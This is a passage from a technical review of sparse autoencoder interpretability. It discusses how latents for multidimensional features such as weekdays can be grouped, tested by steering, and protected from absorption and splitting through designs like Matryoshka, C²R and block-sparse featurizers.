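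### What the spectrum can settle

The variance of the principal components helps most when a group is large. Seven equally common siblings in a regular simplex give six equal components, whereas a flat weekday ring gives two and a cone gives three. The count is much less useful for a small group, because even separate siblings span few dimensions. After their mean is subtracted, three siblings span two dimensions, four span three, and five span four.

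Researchers tend to find those sizes. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) trained vision-model featurizers to activate directions in blocks instead of one at a time, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. The blocks also described activations more compactly than single directions did. This supports treating some directions together, but compactness measured across a whole model can't show whether a particular three-dimensional block holds one curved feature or four related features.

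Unequal frequencies make the two cases even harder to distinguish. A family with one common child and several rare ones could have a steep spectrum, even though each child needs its own dimension. A flat ring in which some days are rare would also have unequal components, but never more than two. Small components therefore need a closer look before anyone dismisses them as noise.

### Intervening on the group's subspace

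Interventions test whether the model uses the group's subspace, which the scores don't measure. To swap one weekday for another, Engels and colleagues used a *circular probe*, a linear map from the model's activations to each day's position on a circle. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, which kept other copies of the day from influencing the answer.

In Mistral 7B, a probe fitted inside the plane found by clustering worked almost as well at layer 8 as one fitted directly to the activations, and it transferred far better to layer 6. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer version of the feature. However, they had already picked out the weekday cluster and still needed labelled days to place the circle within its plane, so the comparison does not test fully unsupervised discovery.

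Swapping one day for another also can't show whether the weekdays form one circular feature or a family of separate ones, because swapping separate features would change the model's answers too. Engels and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on layer 5 of Mistral, moving the activation to points that no real weekday occupies. They tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. But seven separate states arranged around a centre could produce the same pattern by dividing the plane into wedges.

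Losing a latent limits these interventions less in the ring than in a family whose children have directions at right angles. Any two latents in the ring that don't point along the same line span the plane, so researchers could still move the activation to Monday without Monday's latent. In the family, losing a child's latent removes a dimension from the subspace. Researchers can still use the remaining subspace to add the parent, but not what distinguishes the missing child from its siblings.

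### Does anything lie between the weekdays?

If weekdays are one continuous feature, the positions between two days should also be meaningful. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each day in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's answers to questions such as "What is four days after Monday?"

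Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Distances along the curve also correlated at 0.99 with the differences between the model's answers without steering, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. This is good evidence that the model uses the order of the days, which would be odd for a family of interchangeable features. It is weaker evidence of continuity, because the curve connects only seven averages and the steering was at layer 28, close to the output.

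Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps instead, barely changing near each weekday and then changing quickly on the way to the next. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier work suggests this effect is weak where activations normally occur. The effect was weakest at the seven weekdays, and the regions of weak effect extended inward and outward like the spokes of a wheel.

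Gupta and colleagues tested whether discrete weekday tokens in the output produced this pattern by removing all weekday words from the model's possible outputs. The pattern weakened but remained. It also appeared with other prompts and in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, though in GPT-2 XL it appeared mainly for movement along the ring.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for something the gaps could represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues saw the same kind of shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8 percent) of the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model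 predicted, whereas a matched movement outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Weekdays in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters and left the gaps empty.

These experiments used the models' activations rather than groups of SAE latents, but they weaken the standard example of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't require continuity, and seven points on a circle still score well on both of their indices. Weekdays may therefore be both a ring and a family, with seven discrete members whose order the model uses. Keeping the latents in such a group together is justified because their arrangement helps the model compute with days, even if positions between Monday and Tuesday have no meaning.

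## Can the groups be repaired after training, or protected during it?

Researchers can try to restore missing links in an existing SAE, or train one that splits and absorbs less. The repairs after training are mostly proposals, and nobody appears to have measured how many groups any of them recovers. The changes to training have better evidence, but much of it consists of absorption scores. A lower absorption score does not guarantee better groups, and in some idealised cases reducing absorption leaves a clustering algorithm with less information.

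### Searching for shared effects

A general latent and a specific latent that has fully absorbed it never fire together, but both add the general feature's direction. Later layers can use that direction whichever latent added it, so switching off (ablating) either latent should have partly the same effect downstream. This suggests searching for pairs of latents that never fire on the same token but have similar effects when ablated.

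The search uses a second SAE to measure the effects. Suppose the first SAE's "short" latent writes the direction for "short" plus an equal amount of "starts with S", while its general latent writes only "starts with S". Suppose also that the second SAE has a clean latent for each feature. Ablating the "short" latent then changes both of the second SAE's latents, and ablating the general latent changes only the one for "starts with S". If each change has size 1, the effects are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

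A trial of this search on Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs, did not work well. If the measure separated absorbed pairs from the rest, the cosines should have formed two clumps, but they formed only one. The researchers could find convincing examples of absorption at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs looked unrelated. Others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had already used about a million prompts. (Latents for "starts with e" and for pachyderms might look exclusive until the word "elephant" turns up.)

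Comparing effects by cosine may be part of the problem. In the idealised case, the effects have the same cosine as the decoder directions. If later latents respond roughly in proportion to what the first SAE writes, the search reveals little beyond decoder similarity. The real "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, so nearly all of its effect would concern "short" itself. A better test would be whether both ablations change some later latent by a similar amount. The real "short" latent might well pass, because it fires about five times as strongly as the general one.

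The search also misses absorption that the second SAE shares, because the second SAE's general latent doesn't fire on "short" either. Ablating the first SAE's "short" latent then affects only the second's "short" latent, and ablating the first's general latent affects only the second's general latent, so the two ablations have no shared effect. A second SAE trained on the same layer from a different seed might help, but only if it absorbs different words.

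If the search worked, it could return a general latent to its group and remove some spurious singletons. Some of its false alarms might also be useful for regrouping. For example, separate latents for "Barack" and "Obama" never share a token and probably have similar effects, so a researcher might well want them in one group even though neither has absorbed the other. The trial examined pairs and did not build groups from them.

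### Combining cosine and Jaccard

The easiest repair is Engels and colleagues' suggestion to give each edge the larger of its cosine and Jaccard similarities. This would clearly help with a captured feature, where perpendicular latents always fire together, because their Jaccard similarity of 1 would add the links that decoder clustering misses.

For most other cases, the two measures need different thresholds. If two equally common latents share a fraction $s$ of their firings, their Jaccard similarity is $s/(2-s)$, so they must share two thirds of their firings to reach 0.5. Neighbours on a ring that share half of their firings score only 0.33. A healthy general weekday latent scores 0.14 with "Monday", because Monday accounts for a seventh of its firings. At a common threshold of 0.5, nearly every edge would come from the cosine. Replacing each score with its rank among all pairs would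 put the measures on the same scale, but it would also admit more accidental links.

The combination still can't link "short" to "starts with S". No one appears to have published a test of it, so the large improvement that Engels and colleagues expect is still a guess.

### Taking decoder directions apart

If absorption adds a parent's direction to a latent, subtracting that direction should reverse the effect. In the idealised weekday ring, "Monday" became a spurious singleton when it absorbed an equal amount of "starts with M". Removing that component raises its cosine with "Tuesday" from 0.44 back to 0.62 and returns it to the ring.

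To do this, researchers need to know which direction to subtract. A meta-SAE, which decomposes decoder directions into shared components, could supply candidates without labels. It would also let one latent belong to several groups, so "Einstein" could be in both the scientist group and the German group. However, it may miss absorbed components because they are so small. A cosine of 0.12 means that "starts with S" accounts for 1.4 percent of the squared length of the "short" direction. The meta-SAE that Leask and colleagues trained uses only about four components per latent, so it would probably leave out one this small.

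Averaging many latents would make the component easier to detect. If 79 absorbing latents each have a cosine of 0.1 with the letter's direction and are otherwise unrelated, their average has a cosine of 0.67 with it. But this requires knowing which 79 latents to average, and finding them is the original problem.

The encoder may offer a better clue. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues treat a mismatch between encoder and decoder as characteristic of absorption. When absorption is complete in their kind of toy model, the general latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, while the specific latent's decoder adds the parent's. The cosine between the two latents is then −0.71 for their encoders and +0.71 for their decoders. Neighbouring tiles on a ring should have positive cosines for both. Opposite signs could therefore mark an edge as absorption rather than tiling, and checking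 them requires no text. This test would probably miss many cases in TopK SAEs, where a general latent often stays off because other latents are stronger rather than because its encoder cancels the input.

Nobody seems to have used any of these decompositions to rebuild groups and then checked the result against known features.

### Grouping latents by the rules they follow

Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-Xplainers*, group latents by a different kind of evidence. They work with models that forecast fires and detect tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, where the inputs are measured quantities such as humidity and rainfall. Their procedure is roughly this:

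1. For each latent, learn a set of if-then rules that predicts from the input variables whether it fires.
2. Link latents whose rule sets are similar, and treat each connected component as a group.
3. Within each group, measure how often each latent fires together with the others.
4. Flag a latent as absorbed if that overlap is high enough.

The rules predicted firing with about 93 percent accuracy for fires and 85 percent for the storm data. Rules fitted to the model's own neurons reached roughly 71 and 76 percent. Some of the inputs where the latent did not fire came from places near those where it did, so the rules could not rely on location alone.

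The grouping step could mend fragmented groups. Two halves of a split feature may follow similar rules even if they never fire together and their decoder directions differ. The flagging step is more doubtful. If $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires, the overlap for a latent in group $G$ is

$$\rho_i=\frac{\sum_{l\in G,\,l\neq i}|\mathcal{I}_i\cap\mathcal{I}_l|}{|\mathcal{I}_i|}.$$

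In a group that contains only a parent and its child, a healthy child latent fires only when the parent's latent does, so its overlap is 1. A child that has fully absorbed the parent has an overlap of 0. The overlap test would therefore flag the healthy latent and miss the absorbed one, though it can still catch partial absorption, in which both latents fire. Porta and colleagues then calculate a standard absorption score, but only within groups that the overlap test has flagged, so a group with only complete absorption is never scored.

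They found that the absorption score generally rose as the rules became more accurate. This suggests that the rules pick up something real about how latents relate, but it doesn't test whether the groups match multidimensional features. Text also has no named input variables like the 14 in the fire data and the 6 in the storm data, so researchers would have to supply some, such as the first letter or the topic, to extend the method to language.

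### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, trains several SAEs at once inside a single dictionary. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. With $\hat{x}_m$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{S}_m$ as their sparsity penalty, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_m \beta_m\bigl(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\bigr).$$

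In the standard version, every weight $\beta_m$ is 1. General latents tend to end up in the small inner levels, because a small dictionary reconstructs inputs best when its latents represent common features. If the "starts with S" latent failed to fire on "short", the inner level would reconstruct "short" badly, because the latent for that word is in an outer level. The nested loss therefore penalises this kind of absorption.

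The inner levels are also narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of each child's direction to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They proposed a *balance Matryoshka SAE*, which adjusts the weights $\beta_m$ until the two effects roughly cancel.

Their toy model had a parent active on 25 percent of inputs and three children, each active on 15 percent of the inputs that activated the parent. With an inner level of one latent, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. Higher weights led to hedging, and lower weights led to absorption.

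They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five nested levels and ten seeds per setting. Each level had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next level out. SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary ones on feature splitting and on two tests of how well latents detect or control known concepts. They still scored well on absorption. Higher fractions did better on one other test, and the researchers could not explain why. They also found that a single weight can't always balance every family of features, because the right weight depends on how often each child occurs.

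None of this shows that clustering gets easier, and the toy model gives a reason to doubt it. In a perfect SAE for the four features, the general latent has a decoder cosine of 0 and a phi coefficient of 0.34 with each child. Both values are below the thresholds used earlier (0.5 for cosine and 0.35 for phi), so the general latent would be a singleton under either measure. If one child latent had fully absorbed the general feature, and the two features were equally strong, the cosine between the child and general latents would have been 0.71 and decoder clustering would have kept them together. Researchers who switch to a Matryoshka SAE may therefore need to cluster by co-activation instead of decoder similarity, and to lower their threshold.

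### Penalising redundant latents

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual practice of judging sparsity one input at a time. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs. The standard penalty is 100 whether one latent covers them all or two latents cover 50 each, so it does nothing to prevent the split. C²R (cross-sample consistency regularisation) treats each latent's activations over a batch of inputs as a vector and penalises its length, the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty is then 10 for one latent and 14.1 for two, at about 7.1 each.

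The same penalty works against full absorption when the parent often occurs alone. For example, if a parent occurs alone on 200 of 1,000 inputs and with its child on another 50, and both features always have strength 1 when present, full absorption lowers the standard penalty from 300 to 271 but raises the sum of lengths from 22.9 to 24.1.

The sum of lengths does not push absorption all the way to zero, however. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the parent that the child's latent has taken over on inputs with both features, $A$ the parent's total squared activation when it occurs alone, and $B$ the child's total. The penalty reduces absorption only while

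$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}.$$

In the example, $A/B$ is 4, so the push stops at one third. In trained SAEs, the median ratio was about 82, which gives a stopping point of 0.10. Jin and colleagues report that the condition held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked.

Applying this penalty to every pair would merge unrelated latents, so C²R compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour by decoder direction. It multiplies the penalty by their squared cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative. Training can then also reduce the penalty by moving the two directions apart, which can remove absorption that the lengths alone would leave. But the "short" latent's cosine with its letter is only 0.12, which would make the multiplier 0.014, and the latent's nearest neighbour is probably another word. It is therefore unclear how the penalty would act on this case, the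 best-documented example of absorption.

Jin and colleagues compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each with five seeds, 65,536 latents and about 100 active latents per token. C²R and the other two modified designs build on Batch TopK. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions. The KL score measures how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and a score of 1 is perfect.

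| Design | Absorption rate | Average cosine with nearest latent | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds compared with Batch TopK, and Matryoshka cuts it by four fifths. Jin and colleagues write in one passage that C²R has the best absorption result here. Elsewhere they acknowledge that Matryoshka does better and argue that it does so by sacrificing reconstruction, but the loss on this measure is small. The ranges given for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so those two may not differ in absorption. All four designs used between 1.04 and 1.10 latents per letter on the splitting test, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

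The column of cosines matters more for regrouping. An average of 0.099 means at most a fifth of C²R's latents can have a neighbour with a cosine of 0.5 or more, while Batch TopK's average would allow up to two thirds. Much of the decoder graph would lose its edges. Jin and colleagues count the lower similarity as an improvement, which it is if every feature has a single direction. They also warn that C²R may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately aligned.

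C²R might change how latents represent a multidimensional feature such as a circle. It penalises seven latents spaced evenly around the circle, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. Four latents at right angles can represent the same circle with no penalty. Decoder clustering would leave each of these four in its own group, but co-activation could still join them, because neighbours share half of their firings.

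There is even a theoretical reason to hope that C²R helps. Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition for capture. Suppose that $k$ latents exactly span the $k$ dimensions a feature needs, and that every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary has a cosine smaller in size than

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Then an idealised sparse decoder with low enough error captures the feature. The limit is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.20 for three, and C²R brings the average well below both. But the theorem applies only if every pair is below the limit, and it doesn't cover the trained encoder of an ordinary SAE. C²R's published tests don't measure capture, so the idea remains open.

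### Building in a tree

Another option is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* lists trees among the patterns that older work on structured sparsity imposes on active units. In a tree-structured SAE, a child latent may fire only if its parent also fires. This rule makes complete absorption impossible, and the tree records which latents form a family, so researchers don't have to find the family by clustering.

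How much this helps depends on the sparsity rule. Under the standard penalty, moving the parent's direction into the child's latent still lowers the training loss. The parent's activation can shrink almost to zero without violating the tree constraint. Phi would still look normal because it doesn't measure activation strength, but the child's direction would remain mixed. If the SAE instead limits the number of active latents, absorption no longer frees a slot for another latent, because the parent has to fire anyway.

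A tree also requires each child to be a true case of its parent. The "st" latent that absorbed many words beginning with "s" also fires on "RestController", so placing it under "starts with S" would force the general latent to fire on a word that doesn't start with S. A tree also doesn't help with a ring of weekdays, in which no day is the parent of another. Both limits are inferred from the rule and are not experimental results.

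### Training the group itself

A block-sparse featurizer removes the need to reassemble a feature by making the group the unit of training. It divides the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions each. On every input, the usual version keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, where a block's activation is the length of its list of coordinates. Within an active block, all the coordinates can take any value, positive or negative. The reconstruction is

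$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ gives a position in the space they span. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle, which can switch on as a single unit.

This removes the reason to tile. For an ordinary SAE, the average sparsity penalty on a circle of radius 1 approaches its minimum of 1 only as the number of latents grows. A block with two perpendicular directions represents any point on the circle as $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, which always has length 1, so a single block reaches that minimum. This length also stays the same if the axes rotate, so the arbitrary choice of directions around the circle no longer matters.

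*Structuring Sparsity* tested three versions on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, including circles and spheres. Each shape's score was the fraction of its variance reconstructed by the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence. The block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of an ideal method, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. Two other designs with multidimensional units scored 0.71 and 0.38, and small changes towards block sparsity raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.88.

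The baseline is an ordinary SAE, in which each unit has one direction, and one direction can explain only half the variance of a circle. If the matching rule gave the SAE a single latent per shape, its score of 0.53 is weak evidence of what clustering could have recovered from the same dictionary. A fairer comparison would regroup the SAE's latents before scoring them. Bhalla and colleagues recovered all eight of their artificial types of shape by clustering Ising couplings, but they used different data and did not report this score.

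In the image model InceptionV1, a block undid the tiling of curve orientations. Earlier studies had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered them all. The block had 16 dimensions available, and 89 percent of its variance lay in three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn. A regrouping method designed to find a flat circle would have missed part of this feature.

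Block size still has to be chosen, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose it because larger blocks always reconstruct better. *Structuring Sparsity* instead used description length, which is the number of bits needed to record an activation to a fixed accuracy. Recording which 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while recording which 30 of 3,000 separate latents are active takes about 239, although both codes use 30 coordinates. But larger blocks need more bits for the coordinates, and the best size for the image model DINOv3 was between two and four. A feature with more dimensions than its block would still have to split.

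Blocks also don't remove the incentive for absorption. A block with two directions can represent both a child feature and its parent, so one block is active instead of two and the parent's own block can stay inactive. The main experiments in *Structuring Sparsity* measured recovery, compactness and usefulness, but not absorption.

They also all used image models. The researchers suspect that block sparsity would not suit language if applied directly, because language activations may not be sums of a few low-dimensional shapes. Chang and Krutsylo also work with images, using the objects in them to guide what each block learns. The case for blocks in language models is therefore much weaker than the artificial results suggest.

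### Less absorption or better groups

The tests of these designs measure different outcomes, and none of them covers both well.

| Design | Evidence on absorption | Evidence on multidimensional features |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.036, against 0.191 for Batch TopK | One of five designs that, on average, did not capture shapes compactly in Llama 3.1-8B |
| C²R | 0.066, against 0.191 for Batch TopK | None |
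| Block-sparse | None | 0.93–0.97 of variance in artificial data, against 0.53 for a TopK SAE |

The Matryoshka row comes closest to a test of both outcomes. The capture result from Bhalla and colleagues is an average over designs, so Matryoshka alone could have done better, but the result gives no sign that reducing absorption also produces compact groups. There is little reason to expect this, because the nested loss protects general latents, and a ring of weekdays need not include a general latent.

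### Regroup or redesign?

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several things make the co-activation signal less clear, and no grouping method can do better than the tiling it starts from. The researchers would prefer a tool that learns whole geometric objects, but consider regrouping the best option until one exists.

The argument for redesign is strongest where training has removed information that clustering needs. If a general latent has vanished because every child absorbed it, clustering can't bring it back, but a different training loss might have kept it. A redesign can also make its assumptions explicit. For example, the designer of a block-sparse featurizer chooses in advance how many dimensions a unit may have, while setting a clustering threshold involves a similar but less visible choice.

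But regrouping works on SAEs that already exist. Researchers have trained hundreds of them for Gemma 2 alone and labelled many of the latents, and a new design would require them to do all of this again. Jin and colleagues used about 300 GPU hours for their training runs, mostly on a model with 2 billion parameters. Clustering is also easy to repeat with another threshold or similarity measure, whereas changing the block size means training again. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, even if it has divided that geometry badly among its latents.

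Researchers can also combine the two approaches. A Matryoshka or C²R dictionary should have fewer gaps in its latents' activations to disrupt co-activation clustering, and they could regroup its latents with existing tools. They would have to choose the similarity measure again, because both designs make decoder directions less similar.
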